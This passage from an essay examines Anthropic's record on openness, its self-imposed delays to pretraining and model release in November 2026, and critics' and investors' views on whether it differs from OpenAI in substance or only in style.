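However, Anthropic's own record on openness also has a flaw. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, reportedly believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, meaning it would not build models more capable than any that already existed. When a critic raised this with several employees, some said it had never been a commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time. Moskovitz may have misunderstood, but the episode seems similar to what people at OpenAI had complained about, that Altman let listeners believe what they wanted to hear.

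One employee who joined in 2021 has listed events that would make him quit, such as a severe or willful breach of the scaling policy or the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. Others asked him what could count as a breach if the company can rewrite the policy first.

### The delays of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from the share-sale filing the next month that Anthropic would not do much of this unless its rivals did too. A month later, Anthropic acted alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several limits on its own models:

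- The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, which was meant mainly to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of that post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which may set it back more than the pause.

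Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that Amodei himself wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the limits would cost the company much.

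The limit on general release matters most as evidence about 2020. Amodei's company was again holding back new models six years after the argument over GPT-3, with far more revenue at stake. The delay to pretraining goes further than anything he is known to have requested at OpenAI.

### A difference of style or of substance

In *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance, because it pursued scale just as relentlessly. Remmelt Ellen, who blames Amodei's circle for speeding up AI, thinks Anthropic failed to put safety first, which was its original justification. He argues that it moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models to Amazon and the military, and that by starting another competitor, its founders shortened the time available for safety work by more than their research could make up for.

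Amodei answers that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by making safety something its rivals have to compete on. For example, when a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

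Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals then join both the race to be safer and the race to build superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the safety race justifies the race to superintelligence. But he credits the company with sometimes doing the right thing even when that hurts its own interests.

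One such case involved the military customers that Ellen objects to. Anthropic wanted a written promise from the Pentagon not to use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to 虎嗅网. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the government also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have driven away other customers. A company that differed only in style would probably have signed the contract without the promise.

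Jaan Tallinn, who led the first investment in Anthropic, has been accused of helping to start another race. He calls criticism of his investment fair, but thinks the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists and chose investors like him to keep the profit motive from shaping their early strategy. The employee who joined in 2021 thinks commercial success can be part of a good safety strategy. Both men have a stake in the company's reputation, though Tallinn's concession goes against his interest.

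Hao is right about the business, since Anthropic and OpenAI both train the largest models they can, sell access to them and rely on huge investments from technology companies. Her phrase fits the Trust, the non-voting shares and the lost Pentagon contract less well. These are differences of substance, even if they have not slowed the race.

### Why the early choices count for more

Anthropic's later conduct is only indirect evidence of what anyone wanted in 2020. ChatGPT changed the consequences of delaying a release. Someone who sincerely wanted to hold back GPT-3 when OpenAI was well ahead could release Claude quickly in 2025 because rivals had equally good models and a delay would protect nobody. Strict safeguards are also consistent with having wanted only power, since business customers like a careful supplier. The founders also knew that people would compare their conduct with their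 reasons for leaving, which gave them a commercial motive to behave consistently.

Anthropic's choices before ChatGPT are therefore better evidence. It wrote an early form of the Trust into its investment documents in 2021, when it had no product and few outsiders were watching. It kept the first Claude private in 2022, when a release might have made it famous. Both choices support the explanations based on governance and on the manner of release. The founders' 50.1% vote dates from 2026, when the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Amodei's demand in 2020 for a new reporting line and for Brockman's exclusion is more direct evidence of the control he wanted at the time.
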